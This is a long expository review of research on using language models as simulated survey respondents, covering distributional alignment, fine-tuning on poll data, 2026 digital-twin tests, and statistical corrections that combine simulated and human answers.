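An aligned model that gives the same answer 200 times may still have learned how opinion divides. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as a 70/30 choice, and tried ten prompts on each. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, including one that warned GPT-4o about the tendency to repeat an answer, one that showed it 20 answers in the right proportions, and one that asked it to reason step by step. The average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 for each of the eight. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of 20 answers or as a probability for each option. Both averaged 0.03, about as close as a perfect random sampler would come.

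One of the failed prompts shows why better instructions did not help. It told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the corresponding answer. For the 70/30 choice, any number up to 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. The random draw therefore has to happen outside the model, which a researcher can do by asking the model for the probabilities and using ordinary software to draw the answers.

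The score of 0.03 does not measure GPT-4o's knowledge of public opinion, because the prompt contained the correct percentages. GPT-4o had to supply the percentages itself on 100 questions from Pew surveys. Its descriptions of the American public had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for silicon sampling. On the 25 questions where its descriptions were least accurate, they were still closer to the real results than silicon sampling was (0.34 against 0.49).

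Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found this advantage for particular groups, such as Democrats, women and the populations of different countries. They used American and international opinion polls and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives average total variation distances for three of the five aligned models they tested.

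| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a percentage for each option | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Listing 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Reading token probabilities | 0.550 | not listed | 0.495 |

Reading token probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues had done with GPT-3, was worse than splitting evenly over the options, which scored 0.363. Raising the temperature applied to GPT-4's probabilities improved its score to 0.273, but the same correction hardly helped Llama 3 (0.469). Some of the gap between lists and percentages may be sampling error, since 30 random draws from the correct distribution would score 0.115.

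Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how the groups had answered the American polls and the book survey. The human guesses scored 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same questions (lower is better). They point out that the models were only slightly better than the participants, and that nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about other people's opinions.

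The models' predictions about books also contained stereotypes. Simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats. Including the group's real answers to five similar questions in the prompt greatly reduced the error, but this works only if a survey has already asked such questions.

Models may also recall some accurate descriptions from published results, as Doudkin's direct questions about national percentages suggested. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that, for a population without survey data, a researcher cannot check in advance whether the description is accurate.

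### What a description leaves out

Getting the percentages right for every question satisfies only the narrow reading of algorithmic fidelity, because those percentages do not determine how answers to different questions are related. If software draws each answer separately, a group's views on different policies will look unrelated, even if they are closely connected.

Asking for a separate description for each backstory would preserve the links between a person's stated traits and their answers, but would miss any connection between answers that those traits do not explain. Asking for the probability of every combination of answers is impractical, because ten questions with five options each have almost 10 million combinations.

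A researcher could instead build up one simulated person at a time, using the identity

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁).

Software would draw an answer to the first question from the model's stated percentages and add it to the backstory. The model would then estimate the percentage of people with that backstory who would give each answer to the second question. This would produce individual records with linked answers, but the links would be only as accurate as the model's conditional percentages. Aligned models tend to exaggerate how strongly one attitude predicts another, so the records could still be too consistent.

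Lists of answers do not solve the problem, although they look like a group of respondents. When GPT-4o listed 20 coin flips, it tended to alternate between heads and tails. Across all five targets, the answers came in nearly the same order from one list to the next (average rank correlations of at least 0.96). Each list had roughly the right proportions, but its 20 entries were not independent, and nothing connected an entry in one list to the entry at the same position in a list for another question.

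### Varying the wording and the order of the options

Some simulations need individual answers, for example when simulated people react to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues proposed Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, a variation on the method Argyle and colleagues used. Each call randomly combines one of four orders of the answer options, one of three question wordings and one of three ways of placing the backstory in the prompt. The number of calls stays the same, so the method costs nothing extra.

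On the 100 Pew questions, the average distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36, a 21 percent drop. In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing only the order or only the wording produced more than half of the full gain, while moving the backstory added almost nothing. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words produced 13 percent of the full gain. Changing the temperature also had little effect.

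This improvement could come from added noise, since random answers can match a divided group better than unanimous ones, even if the random answers contain no information about the group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that averaging over different answer orders pushes a model's answers toward an even split, so this is a real possibility. The score of 0.36 is also no better than the 0.363 that an even split scored in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, although the questions were different.

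Jang and colleagues ran three tests to rule out noise. They first checked whether simulated Democrats and Republicans gave significantly different answers, which they did on 27 of 50 questions with ordinary silicon sampling and 33 with varied prompts. Random noise would normally hide such differences, so this is some evidence that the method recovers real ones.

They then compared the gap between the parties with Pew's results on 25 questions. The correlation with the real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the number of questions on which the gap had the right direction rose from 16 to 19. That increase of three questions could easily be due to chance.

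In the third test, the pooled answers of two open models moved toward the distributions those models had described, and ended up closer to them than to an even split. But noise can produce the same result. Suppose a model always answers "yes" but describes the split as 70/30. Replacing half its answers with coin flips would give 75/25, which is much closer to 70/30 than to 50/50. The first test is therefore the most convincing of the three, and it suggests a modest recovery of real differences.

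On eight two-option questions, however, the method raised the error of an aligned Qwen2.5 model from 0.150 to 0.222. It may also weaken the links between a simulated person's answers. A simulated person might support one policy because "agree" came first and oppose a related one because "agree" came last. If the format changes at random for every question, it adds variation that is unrelated from one answer to the next, whereas many differences between real people affect several of their answers at once.

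### Training a model to predict survey results

Fine-tuning can change the probabilities a model assigns to answers for a given prompt, which rewording the prompt cannot do. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on real response distributions. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 Pew questions for training, with answers from 22 American groups defined by traits such as region, income, religion or party. Each training example names a group and a question, and the target is the share of the group that chose each option.

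Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the group that chose option k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. For a group that splits 60/40, the penalty is 0 if the model also gives 60/40, 0.02 if it gives 50/50, and 1.18 if it gives 99/1. The penalty is largest when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Preference tuning can push a 60/40 split toward 99/1, and this training pushes it back.

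The researchers tested four base models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions, taken from Pew surveys that were not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows average Wasserstein distances, and the prompting columns use the prompt that worked best for each model.

| Model | Pew, prompting | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompting | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
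|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Predicting an even split across the answers gave a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions, so prompting the smallest model was almost no better. After fine-tuning, that model was more accurate than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Resampling the human respondents gave a distance of about 0.03, so a large gap remained even for the best model. Suh and colleagues estimated that 25 times as much training data would bring Mistral 7B only to about 0.07. Fine-tuning also greatly improved Llama-2-7B-chat, an aligned model.

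The gains extended to age groups, which were missing from the training data. Fine-tuning closed 45 percent of the gap between Llama 2 7B's prompted answers and the human limit for those groups, close to the 47 percent for groups the model had trained on.

A model could lower its average error by getting closer to the general public's answers without learning how groups differ. To check for this, Suh and colleagues measured how far each education group's real answers were from the model's answers when the prompt named a different education group. Among people, answers differ more as the gap in education grows. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six education groups, although it had trained on only two, while the base model did not. This result is better evidence of fidelity than the lower average error because it depends on which groups resemble one another.

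The test is better evidence of how the model handles new topics than of how it handles new time periods. Pew numbers its surveys in order, and 12 of the 14 that supplied the test questions were earlier than any in the training data. The model was mostly using newer opinions to predict answers to older questions, so the results do not show how well it would predict a future change. Each prompt also named only one trait, and Suh and colleagues leave open how well the method works for combinations such as young Hispanic Republicans. Because the model learns one question at a time, it gets no direct training in how a person's answers to different questions are related.

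### When fine-tuning helps the average but not the groups

The benefit depends on what the model learns to match. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models with CultureLLM, which trains a model toward a single answer per question for a whole country, using Germany and Mexico as the targets. Within each country, fine-tuning made simulated groups more alike. The median adaptability score, which measures whether groups differ by the right amount, fell from 0.75 to 0.50 for Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 for Mexico. The models' average answers moved closer to the Mexican average but further from the German one.

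Training a model toward one national answer does not reward it for preserving differences between young and old or between workers and retired people. A researcher who checked only Mexico's national average would have considered the training a success.

To test whether fuller training data would solve this, da Silva and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on complete national response distributions, and another copy on SubPOP. Training on the national distributions brought the model's average answer closer to the survey's in seven of eight comparisons. But the overall fidelity score rose in only three, fell in three and stayed at zero in two, even though the training data included two of the four test questions for most of the countries. The copy trained on SubPOP remained poor at identifying which groups were alike.

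This result is compatible with those of Suh and colleagues, because the second test was much harder for SubPOP. It used groups defined by seven characteristics in five countries, while SubPOP covers American groups defined by one characteristic. The model was also very small. Still, the result means that success with American education groups is not enough to show that a model has learned how social background shapes opinion in general.

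In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models on a wider range of material, including 44,000 interview dialogues and more than 400,000 survey records from several countries, and then on the specific tasks in their benchmark. On the General Social Survey, the resulting models, called SurveyLM, predicted about 51 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o with three examples in the prompt. The Wasserstein distance for groups, which can exceed 1 in their version, was about 0.2 for SurveyLM and 1.0 for GPT-4o.

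In a separate task on attitudes, the gains were especially large for rural residents, people over 75 and people with low incomes. Survey data could therefore help make up for these groups' small share of the pretraining text.

Most of the improvement depended on training for the specific task. On a questionnaire that Lin and colleagues collected themselves, the fully trained models had distances of 0.05 to 0.07. After training only on the broad collection of interviews and surveys, the distances were 2.0 to 2.2, about as bad as before any training. The questionnaire yielded only about ten answers per respondent, so the models had probably trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Predicting answers to those questions would be useful for filling in missing data, but it is much easier than predicting answers to a question nobody has asked. The result is weaker evidence of general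 fidelity than Suh and colleagues' tests on new topics.

### Longer life stories for base models

A base model avoids the losses from alignment tuning, but a list of six traits still contains little information about a person. In 2024, Suhong Moon and colleagues introduced Anthology, a method that gives base models whole life stories instead. They asked a base model open questions such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 stories. They then asked each imagined narrator demographic questions, matched the narrators to real survey respondents with similar traits, and used the stories as backstories for the survey. On Pew questions, Anthology matched human response distributions up to 18 percent better than other ways of writing backstories, and its answers were up to 27 percent more consistent.

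The stories help because two people with the same age, party and income can have very different lives. When people share a short backstory, the model can produce disagreement among them only through random sampling. Giving each person a story puts some of that disagreement in the prompts, which could preserve links between answers that short backstories lose. For example, a narrator who describes losing a job to a factory closure may give related answers about trade, unions and trust in government.

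The model still generates fictional stories, so if it stereotypes rural conservatives, each of their stories may repeat the same stereotype in different words. Matching corrects the mix of ages and incomes, as silicon sampling does, but it cannot correct a false account of what people of a given age and income believe. Anthology also needs a good base model, and the companies behind the strongest models do not release the base versions.

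Suh and colleagues see longer backstories and fine-tuning as complementary, because longer backstories improve the information in the prompt and fine-tuning improves how the model uses it. They started from base models partly because Moon and colleagues had found that base models performed better than aligned ones on this kind of task.

### Tuning that rewards variety

Spectrum Tuning, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to teach a model to follow instructions without losing the spread of its answers. It trains the model on many different answers to the same task instead of the usual single response, so the model has to spread its probability over the range of answers to predict them well. The training data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including people's varied preferences and numerical distributions.

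On datasets not used in training, the resulting models often matched distributions better than both the base models and the ordinary aligned versions. They were also often easier to steer toward an unfamiliar distribution with examples in the prompt. These results support the finding from the stage-by-stage comparisons that instruction tuning reduces variety, and suggest that the cause is the choice of training examples rather than instruction following itself. However, a model that has learned to give varied answers can still be wrong about which answers are common in a particular group, such as retired teachers.

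Jang and colleagues also suggest changes to later training. If reinforcement learning scored groups of answers instead of single ones, ten identical answers could score lower than six of one answer and four of another. They also want developers to ask models the same question repeatedly during evaluation, because a loss of variety can't be seen in a single answer. They did not test these proposals.

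Lyman and colleagues had suggested going further and building a model specifically for social science. SurveyLM is a small step towards this. Another is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training a Llama model on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments, but Lin and colleagues list its training data as having no demographic information. Such data can teach a model how people in general make decisions, but not how decisions differ between groups. A model for studying public opinion would need to learn both, and its training data would need to include answers from the same individuals to many questions.

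### The case against optimizing for fidelity

Amirova and colleagues, who had found that GPT-3.5 lacked algorithmic fidelity to heart patients, argue that fidelity should remain a test for existing models and not become a training target. Part of their reasoning is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. For example, people could add random answers just to reduce the total variation distance. Testing on new questions and groups, as Suh and colleagues did, gives some protection, but only for the properties the test measures. A model trained to match percentages could pass such a test and still get every link between attitudes wrong.

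Amirova and colleagues also raise an ethical concern, because they expect that training directly for fidelity would bring back many of the harmful patterns that other researchers are trying to remove. To imitate hostile people well, a model must produce convincing hostility, and nothing in the training ensures that it will do so only in a simulated survey. The researchers still call it an important open question how to create a relatively "unaligned" model for research without weakening the protections against harmful bias.

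Meister and colleagues share Argyle and colleagues' concern about misinformation and warn against optimizing steerability blindly. But low fidelity only partly protects against misuse. Someone planning a persuasion campaign mainly needs to know which message works best, and GPT-4, an aligned model, already predicted the average effects of messages well. Higher fidelity would probably be more useful for impersonating a group's members online, because aligned models are often too polite and uniform to be convincing.

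### Misportrayal and flattening

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson object to simulated participants because, they argue, language models are likely to misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them, which would mislead researchers who rely on the simulations. They supported this with human studies of four language models, involving 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities.

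Misportrayal can arise because online text rarely states who wrote it. A text that mentions someone's blindness, for instance, may well have a sighted author, so a model asked to answer as a blind person can give an outsider's idea of that person. Flattening occurs because training favors likely answers, which makes less common experiences within a group disappear. Wang and colleagues consider both errors especially harmful for marginalized groups, because others have long spoken for them and treated their members as all alike. They add that putting an identity in a prompt can suggest that the identity determines what a person thinks.

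Fine-tuning on surveys addresses part of this objection. SubPOP links each group to answers its own members gave, which Suh and colleagues note is rare in pretraining data. The model also trains on the full spread of those answers, which counteracts flattening. But surveys still provide little data on small groups. Muslims made up 0.7 percent of the respondents in one of the Pew surveys, which would be about 70 people in a survey of 10,000, so a model trained on their answers would also learn a good deal of sampling error. The method still predicts a certain set of opinions from a label such as "Muslim".

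Making models more accurate cannot fully answer the objection, because participants do more than supply data. They can reject a question's assumptions or raise a concern the researcher had not considered, and a simulation trained on past surveys may not do either. Wang and colleagues are more accepting of models that supplement human participants, for example in pilot studies, than of models that replace them. Suh and colleagues suggest using their method in similar ways, such as testing a survey in advance or deciding which groups need a larger sample.

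### Whether a model can be both safe and faithful

Safety and fidelity conflict much less if a model can represent an opinion without endorsing it. A polite assistant can estimate that 20 percent of a group would express dislike of a minority, just as a pollster can report that figure without sharing the dislike. Asking for percentages makes this distinction explicit, which may be one reason aligned models do better when they describe a group than when they answer as its members.

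The distinction does not solve every problem. In SimBench, the leading models were asked only to estimate other people's answers, yet on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs they often did worse than a guess that divides answers equally among the options. A model's tendency to avoid objectionable views can therefore affect its estimates too. Some research, such as a study of how partisans insult each other, also requires the hostile text itself rather than a percentage. The same sentence could be data in that study or abuse on a public forum, so a filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish the two uses.

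One response is to give the public an assistant with its usual protections and give researchers a base model or one trained for simulation. A single model would then not have to be both inoffensive to users and accurate about offensive people. In line with this, Lyman and colleagues recommend choosing a model according to the research goal. Separating the models also narrows the ethical question, because researchers would have to justify a particular use rather than a change to a product that millions of people rely on.

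A separate model could still leak or attract other users, so its developers might restrict access to approved projects. For many studies, they could also limit the output to percentages for reasonably large groups, with no free text. That would prevent most impersonation, but it would rule out interviews, simulated conversations and any analysis of individual records.

Restrictions also make results harder to check, because other teams need access to the same model. Bisbee and colleagues' experience with ChatGPT showed that a company can withdraw a version that published work depends on, and Grossmann and colleagues had asked for open models partly for this reason. Anyone can already download capable base models, and Suh and colleagues have released their training data and code. Restricting a new research model would therefore reduce the risk only to the extent that that model is more convincing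 than what people can build from these materials.

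## 2026: how faithful current models are, and what researchers can still infer

The largest recent tests of simulated respondents used aligned models with little modification, but gave them far more information about each person than the ten-item backstories of 2022 contained. Researchers call a simulated respondent built from detailed data on one real person a digital twin. Even so, the models were poor substitutes for a survey, though some of their errors matter less than others.

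### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the human answers in OpinionQA and SubPOP, published a test of whether AI-generated answers can reproduce high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and results varied by AI model.

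*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The majority model in the two-group example would make both errors. It makes groups that are 20 points apart look completely opposed, and if 70 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other favored a policy instead, it would show unanimous support in both.

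### Averages and election results

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, measured how far digital twins' average answers are from people's. They used an existing panel of more than 2,000 Americans who had spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. To create each twin, they gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, all of a person's answers, roughly 128,000 characters, and had it answer new questions as that person. They compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 preregistered studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and political donations.

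The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, averaged across all outcomes. The average of n randomly chosen people has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, so about eight people would give a standard error of 0.352σ. Peng and colleagues round this to ten people. For a typical question, asking a dozen random people would therefore estimate the average better than simulating the whole panel. Twins given only a person's 14 demographic traits estimated the averages about as well as twins given the full set of answers.

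Elections are a useful test because nobody can look up the result beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with same-day polling averages in 14 races. It reports a root mean square error on the margin between the two parties of 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially from this result. The number of races is also small, and because a polling average combines several polls, the comparison does not show that synthetic data would do worse than a typical single poll.

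The poll aggregator 50+1 excludes synthetic polls, partly because of *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, a February 2026 paper that queried models daily and compared their answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 election cycle. The paper found that the models' errors consistently went in one direction, which is a particular problem for an aggregator because averaging many simulated polls would not remove them.

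### Telling individuals apart

Peng and colleagues also compared each twin's answers with those of the person it was modeled on. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so an answer one step off on a five-point scale scores 0.75. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and people who had answered an earlier set of questions twice scored 0.817 when their two sets of answers were compared. But twins given only demographic traits were about as accurate as the full ones, so nearly all of this accuracy came from how people in general, or people of a certain age and background, tend to answer.

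The detailed answers did help the twins reflect differences between people. The correlation between human and twin answers across participants, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for only 4 percent of the variance in people's answers.

Correlation and accuracy can change by very different amounts. For an outcome about lack of control, full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlation also does not measure whether the twins' scores vary as much as people's do. They usually varied less, with a smaller standard deviation for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

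A correlation of 0.2 is better than it seems, because many of people's answers are hard to predict from anything else they have said. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus real answers to the target question. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. The twins' result does not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that language models predicted individuals no better than a demographic lookup table, because those models received only demographic traits and the twins' advantage came from the other information.

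Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. The models used people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later answers. One of the two tasks covered recurring questions on subjects such as health, work and politics. In that task, with no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers. That rose to 50.7 percent with 34 background traits, and to 53.1 percent with a summary of earlier answers plus the most relevant ones quoted in full. The best result for any model was 53.6 percent.

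The same information improved the overall distribution of answers much more. For GPT-5.4, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers fell from 0.530 to 0.306, where 0 is a perfect match. But the twins did not reproduce which respondents resembled each other. Jia and colleagues clustered people by their answers, clustered the twins the same way, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and prompt scored between 0 and 0.011, and the other scored 0.133. A company that used these twins to divide its customers into types would mostly get types that don't exist among its real customers.

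Performance depended more on the question than on the model. All three models did best on questions where people mostly agree and on respondents with common patterns of answers. They did worst on subjective questions, divided opinions and unusual respondents, which is where surveys teach researchers the most.

### Who gets misrepresented

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In their Dutch comparison, Jia and colleagues found little difference in performance by gender, age or type of household. The results are compatible because Jia and colleagues did not divide people by education, income or politics, and the two studies used different countries and measures.

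The American twins' answers also deviated from people's in consistent directions. They expressed more trust in other people and in their fairness, and more willingness to pay taxes for universal healthcare. They were also more favorable to hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to be right, which is the hyper-accuracy distortion that Amirova and colleagues had found in simulated patients. Correlations were lower for politics and for questions with a socially desirable answer, such as willingness to donate organs.

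Exaggerated group differences can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues used four aligned models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3, to choose which demographic segment a campaign or product should target. The gaps the models produced between segments were two to four times too large. The models selected the wrong segment in half of the American cases and in up to 72 percent of the international ones. In up to 41 percent of the international cases, they produced a split between segments that does not exist among real people. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

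### Questions nobody had answered yet

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a November 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, gave the simulation an easier task. Survey designers often have more candidate questions than space, so they need to know which are worth asking. To help them choose, a simulation only has to rank the questions correctly.

The study used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of the city and the neighboring county. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profiles of 1,271 participants from 2025 and their answers to 258 questions. On July 8, 2026, before the next survey started, they registered predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. They then ranked the questions by average answer, by variance and by the difference between pairs of groups, and compared these rankings with those from 1,161 real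 respondents. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order. The last column compares random halves of the human sample, which indicates how well any method could do.

| Questions ranked by | Simulated and human answers | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
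| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Memorized results cannot explain the match, because the human answers did not exist yet. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation for averages was higher without them (0.80). Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19. The main weakness is the small number of questions, which leaves a 95 percent interval of 0.34 to 0.90 for the correlation of averages. The researchers also corrected a coding error that had discarded some valid simulated answers. With the predictions as registered, before this correction, the correlation for averages falls to 0.62 and the employment result misses the registered threshold.

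The poor result for ideology is weak evidence about how well GPT-4.1 models politics, because most questions concerned everyday local matters, such as shops, windows and transport, on which conservatives and liberals barely differ. Even the human ranking was therefore mostly noise. The poor result for variance is more informative because the human ranking there was very stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, variance averaged 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among residents.

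The full response distributions differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85 percent of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16 percent of real ones. Only 4 percent of simulated residents knew nothing about the Homeland neighborhood, while 56 percent of real residents said they did not know it. According to the Baltimore study, Pew also found that its digital twins showed more knowledge than real people. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the answers of just 85 people raised the average variance to 0.09 and the rank correlation for variance to about 0.44, but did not improve the ranking of averages.

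### Low fidelity without an identified cause

These tests show that aligned models have low fidelity, but they don't show that alignment tuning is the cause. None of them compares a digital twin with one built on an untuned version of the same model.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the lack of variation in their digital twin study probably comes from the "base LLM". This term could mislead readers, because it refers to GPT-4.1 before it receives personal information, which is already an aligned model. One would expect trusting, cooperative and socially desirable answers if the Assistant's character affected the simulated person's. But Peng and colleagues also suggest that educated and moderate people may be better represented in the model's training data, which would be a problem in pretraining.

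### Choosing questions and generating hypotheses

The Baltimore results support a limited form of piloting. A survey team could simulate answers to its candidate questions, shortlist some based on expected averages and group differences, and spend its budget for interviews and human pilots on those. Jia and colleagues likewise recommend simulated respondents mainly for designing surveys and testing them early.

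Even this use requires care. The simulation put average fear of deportation at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost no variation, so a team might have dropped the question because nobody seemed worried. The real average was 0.16, with eight times the variance. The simulation also predicted that full-time workers would be 0.95 standard deviations more satisfied with local businesses than unemployed people, but the real difference was 0.06. A team that planned its sample size from that prediction would recruit far too few people, the same mistake Bisbee and colleagues had demonstrated with ChatGPT. The study did not test whether teams that use the rankings end up with better questionnaires.

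When researchers use simulations to generate hypotheses, a false lead wastes only the human study that refutes it. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and a simulation supports 8 of the true ones and 27 of the false ones. Testing only those 35 ideas raises the share that are true from 10 to 23 percent, so a limited budget for human studies goes further. But the researcher also loses two true ideas. If the model tends to miss the views of poor or politically extreme people, those lost ideas will often be about them.

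### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Researchers who need to estimate a percentage can combine a large simulated sample with a smaller human one. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call this a mixed subjects design, and the general statistical approach is called prediction-powered inference. Researchers use the human sample to estimate the simulation's average error, then subtract that error from the simulated result.

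Suppose 70 percent of a large simulated sample favors a policy. The researcher also asks 500 randomly chosen people and simulates each of them with the same model and prompt. Of these 500 people, 60 percent favor the policy, compared with 72 percent of their simulated counterparts, so the simulation overstates their support by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from the large sample's 70 percent gives a corrected estimate of 58 percent.

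In symbols, the estimate is

S + (H − s),

where S is the simulated average in the large sample, H is the human average among the 500, and s is the simulated average for those same 500 people. Using the human answers alone would give 60 percent. The correction lowers this to 58 because the simulated counterparts of the 500 were 2 points more favorable than the large simulated sample, which suggests that the 500 happened to include slightly too many supporters.

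If both samples represent the same population, the formula is unbiased however bad the model is. S and s then have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the expected value of H, which is the true percentage. For example, a model that always answered "yes" would give S = 100 and s = 100, so the estimate would be H. Without the correction, the simulated result would stay 12 points too high even with a million simulated respondents, and its tiny margin of error would make it look reliable.

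### How much the simulation adds

A more faithful model makes the corrected estimate more precise. When the simulated sample is very large, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 gaps between a person's answer and the simulated one. The variance of the estimate is then about

Var(y − f) / n,

where y is a person's answer, f is the simulated answer for that person, and n is the number of people. For the human sample alone, it is Var(y) / n. The correction therefore helps only if the gaps vary less than the answers themselves.

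If simulated answers have the same variance as human answers and correlate with them at r, then Var(y − f) = 2(1 − r) × Var(y). At r = 0.2, close to the average for the digital twins, this is 1.6 times the variance of the human answers. The standard error rises from 2.2 points for the 500 people alone to 2.8 points after the correction, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate without the simulation.

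A weight w solves this problem:

H + w × (S − s).

This formula matches the earlier one at w = 1 and uses only the human answers at w = 0. When the simulated sample is very large, the best weight is r times the standard deviation of the human answers, divided by the standard deviation of the simulated answers. This weight reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − r²) times that of the human sample alone. In the example, with r = 0.2 and equal standard deviations, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 60 − 0.2 × 2 = 59.6 percent. The table shows how many people a researcher would need to survey to get the same precision without simulation.

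| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Equivalent sample, full correction | Equivalent sample, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 313 | 521 |
| 0.3 | 357 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,389 |

At the average correlation Peng and colleagues found, adding an unlimited supply of digital twins to a sample of 500 people is worth about 21 additional people. Pollsters already get part of this small gain without a language model, because they weight their samples by demographic traits. The gain can be larger on particular questions. For the outcome with a correlation of 0.555, the 500 people would be worth about 720.

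### Conditions for the correction

The 500 people must be a random sample of the target population, or the researcher must weight them to represent it. If people who agree to take surveys differ from everyone else in ways the weights don't correct for, the measured gap will be wrong for the population. The backstories in the large simulated sample must also represent the same population.

The answers must also come from people. Pew Research Center warned in May 2026 that bad actors use AI to fake survey responses at scale, particularly in opt-in surveys, which anyone can join online. Pew avoids this by selecting home addresses at random. If some of the 500 respondents are language models, the measured gap will be too small, and the correction will remove only part of the simulation's error.

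The model, prompt and settings must be the same for both samples. An update halfway through, like the one that changed ChatGPT's ratings in July 2023, would make the measured gap useless for the remaining answers. Researchers should not fine-tune the model or choose the prompt on the same human answers they use to measure the gap, because the model would look more accurate for those 500 people than for anyone else. They can set some answers aside, or split the sample and swap the roles of the two halves.

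Correcting the estimate for a whole population does not correct the estimates for its subgroups. Suppose a population has two equal groups. Real support is 60 percent in the first and 56 percent in the second, while simulated support is 80 and 60 percent. The overall gap is −12 points, as before. Subtracting 12 points from each simulated figure gives 68 and 48 percent. The estimated difference between the groups is still 20 points, but the real difference is 4. The researcher has to measure the gap separately in each group, with perhaps 250 people in each, and the sample for a small minority may be too small to help much.

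The method also needs human answers to every question it corrects. So it can make a survey somewhat cheaper or more precise, but it cannot replace a survey on a topic that none has covered before.

### Prediction and measurement

In a May 2026 statement, Pew accepted that AI may become better at imitating people's answers but still objected to simulated polling, because it considers asking real people about their views a core philosophical point of polling. On this view, a poll gives people a say, however small, in what others believe the public wants. If a government cites a simulation in which 58 percent support a policy, nobody has expressed that support, even if the figure is correct.

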